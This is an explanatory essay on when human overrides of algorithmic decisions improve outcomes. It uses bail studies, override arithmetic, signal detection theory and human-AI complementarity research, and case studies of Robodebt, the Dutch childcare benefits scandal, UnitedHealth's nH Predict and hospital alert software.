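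Angelova and colleagues tested part of this by repeating their analysis within groups defined by age, race, education and the severity of the charge. If judges did badly only because they were lenient with young defendants, they should have done about as well as the algorithm when choosing among young defendants. The results within groups were similar to the overall results, so broad sympathy for one of these groups doesn't explain the errors. The test can't detect reasons that differ from person to person within a group, such as having small children at home, and those reasons matter most for individual justice.

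Another worry is that arrests are a poor measure of crime. Police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so a judge who discounts a Black defendant's record for that reason may be right about the person and still look wrong in the data if police arrest the person again. The researchers found much the same pattern when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where police patrol. People also miss court for innocent reasons, such as a lack of transport or childcare, but that is little reason to think the weaker judges saw something important that the algorithm missed.

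An unmeasured aim also can't excuse every bad override. It doesn't excuse a judge who detains a low-risk defendant because somebody else committed a violent crime last week, since nothing about the defendant has changed. Nor does it excuse a hiring manager who rejects an applicant for not sharing a hobby. A manager who deliberately hires people who have been out of work for years is easier to defend, because their leaving soon afterward wouldn't prove that hiring them was wrong.

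The reply fails most clearly when leniency differs by race. If judges in Virginia spared white defendants with high scores because they were young, ill or remorseful, they owed the same leniency to Black defendants for the same reasons. Some of the difference could come from facts that the court records omit. But a court that relies on this explanation should be able to name those facts, because an explanation as vague as "the judge saw something in him" could be used to justify any pattern of leniency.

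Kentucky is a harder case, because most of the gap arose between judges who may each have treated their own defendants alike. A strict judge in a mixed county could believe that money bail protects people there. That belief would be a reason for the legislature to reconsider its cutoff, or for the judge to set bail in cases where the danger is plain. It doesn't justify making a moderate-risk defendant's chance of avoiding money bail depend on the county where the police made the arrest.

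## Under what conditions does an override improve the result?

Overrides had different effects in Allegheny County and in the bail courts. Whether they help depends on how often the system is wrong, how well the reviewer spots its errors, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose a benefits agency's software denies 1,000 claims, and an officer reviews every denial. Let p be the share of denials that are wrong. The officer overrides a share h of the wrong denials and a share f of the correct ones. Each right override brings a benefit B, such as rent for a family entitled to it. Each wrong override has a cost K, such as money paid to someone with no claim. Compared with leaving every denial in place, overrides help on balance when

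p × h × B > (1 − p) × f × K

If p is 10%, then 100 of every 1,000 denials are wrong and 900 are correct. An officer with an h of 60% and an f of 10% overturns 60 wrong denials and 90 correct ones, so B must be more than 1.5 times K for the overrides to improve the result. Most of this officer's overrides are mistakes, even though the officer catches most of the errors and leaves 90% of the correct denials alone, because there are nine times as many correct denials as wrong ones.

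The officer's override precision is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Overrides help when precision exceeds K / (B + K). If the two mistakes do equal harm, more than half of the overrides must be right. If a wrongful denial does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, more than 20% must be right. A manager who calls 40% a failure is therefore assuming something about the relative size of B and K. For a family facing eviction, B could be many times K. In child protection, wrongly closing a report may leave a child in danger, so K could easily be larger than B.

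### Better systems and blanket review

Suppose new software has an error rate of 2% and the officer's h and f stay the same. Only 20 denials are wrong, and the officer corrects 12 of them but also overturns 98 correct ones. Precision drops to 11%, and B must be about 8.2 times K. If each review takes 20 minutes, the officer spends about 28 hours for every right override, compared with less than 6 under the old software.

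The same problem arises in medical laboratories. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that when an error such as a contaminated sample is rare, a slightly higher rate of false alarms can create a lot of manual checking. It recommends reporting the share of alerts that are correct and the workload they create, as well as overall accuracy.

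The officer's h and f would probably change too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of mammography without AI, found that when 1% of cases had cancer, clinicians missed cancers that they caught when half of the cases did. They also raised fewer false alarms at the 1% rate, but that difference was not significant. In an experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock model drew boxes around letters that people were searching for. The more accurate the model was, the more likely people were to accept a box around the wrong letter.

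So h is likely to fall as systems improve. The error rate f may also fall, but perhaps not far enough. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic automation shows that people depend more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but their dependence grows less than the improvement warrants. If h fell to 40% and f to 4%, the officer would make 8 right overrides and 39 wrong ones, and B would have to be 4.9 times K. The overrides would be easier to justify than in the first calculation, but 12 of the 20 people wrongly denied would get no help.

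Reviewing fewer files can work better. Suppose the agency can pick out 100 denials that contain 12 of the 20 errors, perhaps because two registers disagree about the address. With the original h and f, the officer makes about 7 right overrides and 9 wrong ones, so overriding breaks even when B is only about 1.2 times K. If B is 4K, reviewing all 1,000 denials does net harm equal to 50 wrongful payments, while reviewing the selected 100 does net good equal to preventing 20. However, nobody reviews the other eight errors, and the gain depends on the agency being able to tell which denials are doubtful.

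### Sensitivity and threshold

An officer can catch more errors by overriding more often, but this also overturns more correct denials. Signal detection theory distinguishes overriding more often from judging more accurately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer tells wrong decisions from right ones. The *threshold*, which the paper calls response bias, is how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs before stepping in.

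In the usual version of the model, every denial gives the officer some impression that it is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong denials, but some correct denials look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the officer with an h of 60% and an f of 10%, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 denials, at the original 10% error rate, if the officer's threshold falls or sensitivity rises by half a standard deviation.

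| Officer | h | f | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | B must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | 1.5K |
| Lower threshold | 77% | 22% | 77 | 195 | 2.5K |
| Higher sensitivity | 77% | 10% | 77 | 90 | 1.2K |

Both changes help 17 more people, but lowering the threshold also adds 105 wrong overrides, so it is worthwhile only if B is at least about six times K. Only about 14% of the added overrides are right, so the officer's overall precision of 28% overstates their accuracy.

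A lower threshold can still be the correct choice. For a single case, the officer should override whenever the chance that the denial is wrong exceeds K / (B + K). When a wrongful denial means losing a home, this value may be small, and an officer who waits for strong evidence does harm. The best threshold also depends on p, so an officer who was right to intervene often under the old software should demand more evidence under the new software.

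Detecting unfairness is harder to score than detecting inaccuracy because, as Langer and colleagues point out, somebody has to choose a standard of fairness. If the claimant missed a deadline while nursing a dying parent, overriding the denial is a false alarm by the standard of the agency's rule, but it catches an error if the standard is individual justice. An agency that has not chosen a standard can't say how sensitive its officers are to unfairness.

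### Does concern for others make people more careful?

Caring about the claimant could plausibly make an officer more willing to override on the same evidence, or make the officer read the file more closely and so judge better. The best evidence comes from experiments on decisions made by people rather than by AI.

In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to check a company's decisions about pay raises. Participants first learned through practice that an employee deserved a raise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. They then saw 256 close cases, each with a name, a portrait, the three scores and the decision of a panel of supervisors, and flagged the decisions that might be biased. Because the researchers knew which decisions broke the rule, they could measure sensitivity and threshold separately.

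Refusing a raise harms the employee, while granting an undeserved one does not. Across the first three studies, participants' threshold for flagging a decision was 0.24 to 0.52 standard deviations lower for refusals. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones, was only 0.04 higher. In the third study, which had 487 participants, the estimates imply that people flagged roughly 80% of wrongful refusals and 20% of correct ones, compared with about 70% of undeserved raises and 10% of deserved ones. When the panel instead assigned trainees to one of two equally respected departments, so that neither decision was more harmful, the difference in threshold disappeared.

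A fifth study found that harm had its effect by changing who participants thought deserved a raise, not by making them more ready to blame an undeserved outcome on bias. They seem to have been more generous than suspicious. An officer who feels sorry for claimants may likewise interpret the entitlement rule too loosely and believe that the software broke it.

These experiments varied harm but did not measure how much participants cared. They also left little room for caring to improve judgment. In the first study, correct answers took about five seconds on average, and participants could not open a file or call a colleague. If caring raises sensitivity mainly by making people look for facts that are not on the screen, this design could not detect that effect.

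*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment on AI advice with 373 people. This is consistent with a lower threshold for overruling accusations, although people may reject them for reasons other than sympathy, such as not wanting to be responsible for a false accusation.

Some evidence from radiology suggests that seeing a patient's face might make radiologists more conscientious. *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* reports a preliminary study in which radiologists assessed lines and tubes on portable X-rays more accurately when they had photographs of the patients. But a photograph can also show where a tube enters the body, and this extra information may explain the whole effect.

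The case for a lower threshold is therefore much stronger than the case for more care. Researchers could test directly whether reviewers take more care when a mistake would hurt someone else. They could let reviewers spend extra time opening more documents, vary who would suffer from a mistake, and record the documents opened and the errors caught.

### Fewer errors and a wider gap

Suppose software wrongly denies 80 claims from renters and 20 from homeowners, and each group made the same number of valid claims. Reviewers can reduce these errors in several ways.

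| Share corrected: renters, homeowners | Renters still denied | Homeowners still denied | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 20 | 100 | 4:1 |
| 60%, 60% | 32 | 8 | 40 | 4:1 |
| 40%, 80% | 48 | 4 | 52 | 12:1 |
| 65%, 80% | 28 | 4 | 32 | 7:1 |

Correcting 60% of the errors in each group is even-handed, but it leaves renters four times as likely as homeowners to suffer an error. To narrow the ratio, reviewers would have to correct a larger share of renters' wrongful denials than of homeowners'. When they correct 40% of the renters' errors and 80% of the homeowners', they remove nearly half of all the errors, but the ratio triples. The difference between the groups falls from 60 people to 44, so an agency could truthfully report that the disparity had grown or shrunk, depending on the measure.

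In the last row, both groups do better than under even-handed review, yet the ratio is worse. The agency should not give up those corrections just to improve the ratio, but it should find out why its officers catch more errors for homeowners. If homeowners send in better documents, officers could ask renters for the same ones. If officers believe homeowners more readily, they are showing selective adherence and leaving in place wrongful denials they could have corrected.

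### When helping one applicant displaces another

The table assumes that correcting a denial adds a payment. If the number of places is fixed, an override takes a place from somebody else, and the number of people turned away stays the same.

Suppose an agency has 100 flats and ranks 300 families by need. An officer learns that the family in 140th place has a disabled child whom the records omit, and moves it up to 60th. The family in 100th place loses its flat. If the first family's need is 9 on some scale and the displaced family's is 6, the override gains 3 points, although the officer sees only the family whose need is 9. If the child has in fact moved away and the first family's need is 5, the override loses only 1 point, because the flat still goes to a family in need.

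The officer has read only one of the two files. If one in five families near the cutoff also has an unrecorded need worth 5 points, the displaced family's expected need is 7, and the expected gain falls from 3 to 2. An officer who learns of such needs only when a family phones will keep displacing families that did not phone. It would be fairer to ask every family near the cutoff the same question, or at least to read the displaced family's file before moving anyone. Either check takes more time than a single override, but without one the officer can't know whether the swap helped.

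The same problem arises when the number of burdens is fixed. If the agency must open 50 fraud investigations a month and an employee clears one claimant, it will investigate the 51st person on the list instead. If that person is also honest, the override has moved the investigation from one honest claimant to another. The agency could avoid this by letting the total fall to 49.

### When a person and a system together beat both

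The override test compares the reviewer's decisions with the system's. A stricter standard, which researchers call complementarity or synergy, requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) shows when this is mathematically possible.

In one invented example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and two kinds of patient record are equally common. The figures are average errors, measured in grades, and the weight is how much the final grade depends on the doctor's own judgment.

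| Kind of record | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Doctor using algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder for the doctor | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Harder for the algorithm | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The combination beats the algorithm even though the doctor is less accurate on average, because the doctor has more influence where the algorithm is weak. In another example, the doctor and the algorithm each have the same average error as before, but the doctor's judgment gets 90% of the weight where the algorithm is better and 10% where the algorithm is worse. The combined error is then 0.79, higher than for either alone.

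When the algorithm is better on average, the general condition is

(H − A) × average weight < covariance of the weight with the algorithm's relative weakness

H and A are the average errors of the doctor and the algorithm. The algorithm's relative weakness on a kind of record is how far its error rises above its own average, minus how far the doctor's error rises above the doctor's own average. For the records in the table, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, equals the combination's improvement over the algorithm.

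A reviewer and an AI system together can't outperform the better of the two if the system is at least as good as the reviewer on every kind of case. They also can't if the reviewer gives the system the same weight every time, as when an officer always averages their own estimate with the system's or overrides a fixed share of denials at random.

Donahue and colleagues also found a fairness problem. Whenever the combination beats both the person and the algorithm, at least one kind of case does worse than it would with the person alone. In the table, the error for records that are harder for the algorithm rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If using the algorithm improved every kind of case, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on all of them, and the combination could not beat it. In another example, the combined system has the lowest average error, but the gap between its best-served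 and worst-served cases is slightly wider than for either the human or the algorithm alone.

The proof assumes that for each kind of case the combined error lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's. But a doctor who uses the algorithm's result to ask the patient a better question might make fewer errors than either would alone. The kinds of case also need not match social groups. If Black and white patients have the same mix of records, both groups can gain on average, but if the records that are harder for the algorithm come mostly from one group, that group may lose.

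People and AI working together don't usually outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever was better. The same researchers' 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a corresponding gain of 0.64 and shortfall of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 where people were stronger than the AI, and fell short by 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

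Given these averages, an agency should doubt that adding an officer to a strong system will improve its decisions, but it can't use them to predict what will happen to its own denials. The tasks ranged widely, and the measures of performance included speed and creative quality. AI agents also selected the newer papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples by hand.

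### What the reviewer needs

The formal results imply that a reviewer must sometimes know something relevant that the model does not. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a probabilistic model and seven clinical datasets. Synergy required people and the system to correct each other's errors, which worked better when they made different ones. The paper also observed a problem with high-performing AI, which it calls the "dominance trap". An officer who checks a denial against the same out-of-date register as the software will repeat its mistake, however much the officer cares about the claimant. Child protection staff in Allegheny had an advantage because they could still read the original records.

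Having more information is not enough, since it made most of the bail judges less accurate. Skill protects only partly against bad advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a mammography experiment in which readers were right about 80% of the time when the system's advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often introduce such systems to overcome the failings of the same people they then ask to supervise them.

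Reviewers also need time to find the relevant fact. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several reasons supervisors miss signs of a problem, including too little time to view the information, badly designed screens, and a lack of attention, motivation or training. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. In an agency where all three conditions hold, h could be far below 60% even among capable officers.

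Learning how earlier decisions turned out may help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants received such feedback. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with positive synergy when participants also got feedback and negative synergy when they did not. In the newer studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI improved more over people working alone when the AI's advice was explained. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can help people do better than they would alone while still leading them to accept bad advice or reject good advice. Both findings come from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, so neither establishes the effect of feedback or explanations alone.

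Benefits officers usually hear more about claims they wrongly paid than about denials they wrongly upheld. A later check may reveal that a paid claim was dishonest, but a claimant whose denial is upheld may just give up. The agency can calculate override precision from the overrides alone, but to estimate h it must also investigate a sample of the denials that officers upheld. Otherwise officers learn only when they were too lenient, and will probably raise their thresholds for overriding even if they already miss most of the mistaken denials.

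### Applying overrides evenly

Reviewers who meet all these conditions may still override decisions more readily for some people than for others. In the pay-raise experiments, participants more readily flagged refusals to women and raises for men. When the researchers reversed the panel's bias so that it favoured women, the people wrongly refused were all men, yet this tendency almost disappeared rather than reversing. The effect was small, but it suggests that people are slower to notice victims who do not match their idea of a victim.

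Hiding group membership from the algorithm does not solve this problem and can make it worse. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a person who exaggerates a difference between two groups. Suppose a recruiter believes that men score 10 points higher than women on a maths test, when the true gap is 2. If an algorithm reports only the overall average of 70, the recruiter guesses 75 for men and 65 for women, because the average is consistent with that belief. If it reports separate averages of 71 and 69, a recruiter who gives the data and the old belief equal weight guesses 73 and 67, which reduces the gap to 6 points. If the employer used the algorithm's figures directly, hiding group membership would instead reduce the gap, from 2 points to 0.

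Gillis and colleagues asked 1,241 people to guess other people's scores on a maths test that women had on average done slightly better on. Participants who saw averages for men and women combined guessed that men had done better. With separate averages, the difference between guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero. These results are preliminary, and the participants do not seem to have simply thought less of women. Without the separate averages, they rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. With the separate averages, they rated the women higher, which was more accurate but widened the gap between the groups.

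Information about groups can also increase discrimination, as it did when the Joint Research Centre's generic system made recruiters more likely to choose men. It moves reviewers' beliefs towards what the data show, so it narrows a gap only when they believe the gap is larger than the data show.

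## What stops employees who see the harm from preventing it?

Employees can notice a system's mistake and object with good evidence, and still fail to stop the harm. In Australia, a compliance officer warned her agency in writing that it was raising debts people did not owe. In the Netherlands, a legal adviser told her managers to compensate parents whose childcare benefits they had stopped. Staff at an American company complained that patients were losing rehabilitation care they still needed. The company denies that its software decided anyone's care.

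### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments from people suspected of under-reporting their income. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A* of an Australian Public Service Commission taskforce report. Its rule-based software applied a fixed formula and used no machine learning.

The tax office knew how much each person had earned in a year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The scheme therefore spread the annual figure evenly across the year. Suppose a student receives benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then works for the other 13 and earns $26,000. She reports all of this correctly. Averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, she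 appears to have been overpaid by $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total, even though she owes nothing.

An officer could have caught this by looking at payslips or phoning the employer. Robodebt instead made recipients prove the debt was wrong, which The Canberra Times says required enormous and often impossible efforts to collect evidence. Officers still worked on the files in the scheme's first version, but the later online version could raise a debt without an officer checking it first.

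In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and to the department's Compliance Help Desk. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her as writing that officers had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" and were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act". She could question her instructions, but she could not change the formula or stop the department from using it.

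People with more influence over policy also had doubts. While the scheme was still a proposal, an official named Kimber drafted an email warning that it would fundamentally change how the government assessed income and that current law did not support it. Somebody later toned the wording down. In December 2016, the tax office wrote to the department with concerns about the use of tax data.

Taylor's warnings had no effect. She retired in July 2017, and the scheme continued for more than two years after that. In December 2022 she described what she had seen to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. Its *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair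 nor legal". The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. Unlike Robodebt, the model learned from past cases. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority condemned as discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who checked an application were not told why its score was high.

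The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the law, as the tax administration and the courts applied it until 2019, determined how much a family had to repay. Parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family's childcare bill is €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents pay €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. They are €200 short, which is one sixtieth of the bill. A proportional rule would require them to repay one sixtieth of the benefit, about €167, while the all-or-nothing rule would require them to repay the full €10,000.

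The discrimination in choosing whom to investigate came partly from the model, but the law made the debts large even when the mistakes were small. That rule would have ruined families even if officials had picked them at random. Under a proportional rule, officials using the model would still have investigated non-Dutch parents unfairly often, but a small mistake would have cost a small sum.

Managers added a third source of harm by treating whole groups of parents as suspects. In a case known as CAF-11, or "Hawaii", a fraud team investigated a childminding agency, and officials stopped its clients' benefits while asking them for information. Many of these parents could no longer use childcare. The scandal's best-known internal warning was about these decisions, which people made, and not about an algorithm's output.

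Sandra Palmen, who coordinated legal questions in the benefits department, wrote that warning. In December 2016 her manager had asked her to look into how the department was handling CAF-11. *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), a government letter to parliament, dates her memo to 13 March 2017, days after the country's highest administrative court ruled that the tax administration had broken the law. In the memo, she concluded that the tax administration had acted reprehensibly, and she advised a complete change of course and compensation for the parents.

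Palmen could advise but couldn't restore a payment or offer a settlement. PwC, the accounting firm that reconstructed the memo's history for the government, found an internal message stating that a coordinator in her position escalates matters to the management team, which ran the department she was criticising. At least ten officials received the memo in 2017, and a working group considered compensation. But the department's director did not discuss the memo with the head of the tax administration, preferring to wait for an investigation by the national ombudsman.

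Three years later, a colleague told Palmen that government auditors had left her memo out of their report. The auditors told PwC that the memo contained nothing new about when senior officials had learned of the problems. Parliament received the full text in December 2020. In a written exchange about the memo's history, *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Omtzigt and Van Huffelen, 2021), Omtzigt, a member of parliament, said it had been kept from almost everyone for two and a half years. By then, tens of thousands of parents had faced demands for repayment. The government resigned in January 2021.

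### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict is a statistical tool that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital. It does so by comparing the patient with about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers. Since July 2019, a company called naviHealth has used it for members of UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020.

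Employees at naviHealth complained in 2021 that people higher up in the company were blocking their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. The health news outlet STAT (2023), which obtained internal messages, reported that several of the patients still needed daily infusions for infections. One employee complained that the blocking was "still happening". In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), the STAT reporter Bob Herman said that some UnitedHealth employees spoke of a "moral crisis".

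On paper, these employees had more authority over individual cases than Taylor or Palmen. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), roughly 2,000 care coordinators, including registered nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they cannot tell whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who can deny coverage. A coordinator who thought the AI had predicted too few days of care could therefore, in principle, approve more.

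STAT reported that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and pressured employees to follow the algorithm's predictions almost exactly or be fired. HEALTH CARE un-covered dates the target to 2023.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict helps families and staff plan for a patient's discharge, such as by arranging home care. It says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. But it also says coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. A prediction can therefore lead to an earlier denial by prompting an earlier review, even if the physician never sees it. The company adds that coordinators set these dates using their own clinical judgment.

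In records that Ross and Herman obtained for STAT, a naviHealth medical director cited a predicted stay of 16.6 days while arguing that a patient named Walter no longer qualified. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying two days later. Security Health Plan was another naviHealth client, so the case doesn't show what happened to UnitedHealthcare's members. It also doesn't prove that the medical director would have decided differently without the prediction.

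Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 90% is weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials, though people have quoted it as the AI tool's error rate.

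The case is still far from trial. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the legal claims because federal Medicare law took precedence over them. He let the breach of contract claims continue. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims.

UnitedHealth then argued that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) rejected this argument in March and required the company to produce performance, pay and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017. The company did not have to disclose nH Predict's source code or data. The court also cited a Senate finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital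 stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because it began using both together, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to treat the case as a class action and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. These dates may have changed, because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September asked both sides to propose an extension. It also allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) explains that the amendment concerns the "filed-rate" doctrine, which can limit lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for their plans. Georgetown Law's litigation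 tracker lists another scheduling order on 18 September, but no ruling on whether nH Predict replaced physicians.

### Nurses who disagree with alerts and staffing software

Bedside nurses can see the patient, but they may still have to follow software they believe is wrong. In 2023, Lisa Bannon of the Wall Street Journal reported that an AI system had alerted Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system looked for patterns seen in earlier sepsis patients. Beebe believed that the patient's leukaemia explained the blood results. Under the hospital's rules, she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and risked discipline if she was wrong, so she followed it and drew the patient's blood. The patient did not have sepsis.

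The hospital had a reason to make overrides difficult. If missing a case of sepsis does 200 times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test, a nurse should skip the test only when she is more than 99.5% sure that the alert is wrong. Beebe was right once, but that doesn't show she was that certain. Asking a doctor, though, already protects the patient from a nurse's mistake. Threatening the nurse with discipline as well makes her less likely to ask, so the hospital learns less about when its alerts are wrong.

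Nurses are even less able to override staffing software. Some hospitals use it to score how much care patients need and to decide how many nurses to put on a shift. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, an American union, most nurses whose hospitals used such scores said the scores did not match their own assessments. The union campaigns on this issue, and the survey did not independently measure who was right. But even a nurse who is right can't solve the problem by treating one patient differently, because only a manager can send another nurse.

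### Why objections failed

A target for agreement discourages overrides whether or not they are correct. For the predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. naviHealth's reported target applied to stays overall, so one stay could exceed its prediction by more than 1%, but the extra days could then put pressure on other patients' stays. Suppose the target applies to each coordinator's caseload, and one coordinator's patients have a combined prediction of 1,000 days. If one patient needs three extra weeks and everyone else stays exactly as long as predicted, the total is 1,021 days, which is 11 days over the limit. The coordinator can miss the target or cut 11 days from the other patients' stays, even though none of them needs less care than before.

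Such a target can also hide the tool's mistakes. If a patient who needs 24 days goes home after the predicted 17, the prediction looks exactly right in the records. An employer who later checks predictions against actual stays may conclude that the tool is accurate and that staff had no reason to overrule it.

A heavy caseload can have much the same effect, even without a target. In a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. No doctor could judge a patient's needs in that time. In Robodebt, the government wanted to save billions of dollars, and properly checking the debts would have used up part of the savings. If each check took two hours, checking the 381,000 cases of wrongful recovery would have taken one officer about 450 years of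 full-time work, and the correct debts would have needed checking too.

Some employees lacked the information to make a strong case. The Dutch staff who checked high-risk applications did not know what to look for, and might have taken an innocent gap in the paperwork as the reason for the score. Taylor, by contrast, knew about evidence that could disprove a debt but had instructions to ignore it. Access to a claimant's file would have helped the Dutch staff, but it would have achieved little in Australia unless staff were also allowed to act on what the file contained.

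The objections that did get through went to people who were responsible for the practice and had a lot to lose by agreeing. Taylor wrote to a help desk in the department that ran Robodebt, and Palmen wrote to the managers whose conduct she had called reprehensible. A manager who accepts that one debt is wrong loses a few thousand dollars in expected savings, but one who accepts that the formula is unlawful has to give up the scheme and admit that earlier debts were wrong too. If objections go to the system's owner, the least important ones are therefore likely to be handled best.

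Fear of discipline is only part of the explanation. It probably kept some naviHealth staff from approving longer stays, and it influenced Beebe. But Taylor, Palmen and some naviHealth employees objected in writing. Legal protection for reviewers might lead more people to speak up, but it would not by itself have made anyone act on those objections.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the blamed human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Accounts of both accidents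 put much of the blame on the operators or pilots, although automation and poorly designed displays had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

Human sign-off on an adverse decision can create the same situation. Suppose a medical director has ten minutes to review a case, a prediction influenced the date it arrived, and the director denies a stay the patient needed. The company can truthfully say a physician made the decision. The physician will struggle to show that the deadline, the workload or the prediction mattered, because none of them appears in the reason for the denial.

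In Albright's model, bail judges could share blame with the legislature by following its recommendation. Elish's argument suggests that following a system may protect employees less. A nurse who wrongly ignores an alert has broken a rule, but if she follows a mistaken alert, she may still have to explain why she didn't use her professional judgment. Employees in this position have good reason to document their disagreement, which protects them but may not help the patient.

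The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the three cases only partly. In Robodebt, welfare recipients, not employees, had to deal with the errors by finding old payslips or paying. The royal commission then examined ministers and senior officials, so it did not mainly blame junior staff. In the American lawsuit, the plaintiffs are suing the companies, not the physicians who signed the denials. Organisations therefore risk creating a moral crumple zone when they assign responsibility, but an outside investigation can prevent this by looking at who designed the work.

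### Would braver employees have been enough?

Even if more employees had refused to go along, these harms might still have happened. If Taylor had quietly closed ten wrong debts a week from early 2016 until she retired, about 70 working weeks, she would have helped 700 people. That is a great deal of good for one person to do, but it is fewer than one in 500 of the people from whom the government wrongfully took money. The formula would have kept producing debts for everyone else, and once the online system was raising them by itself, she might have had no files to close.

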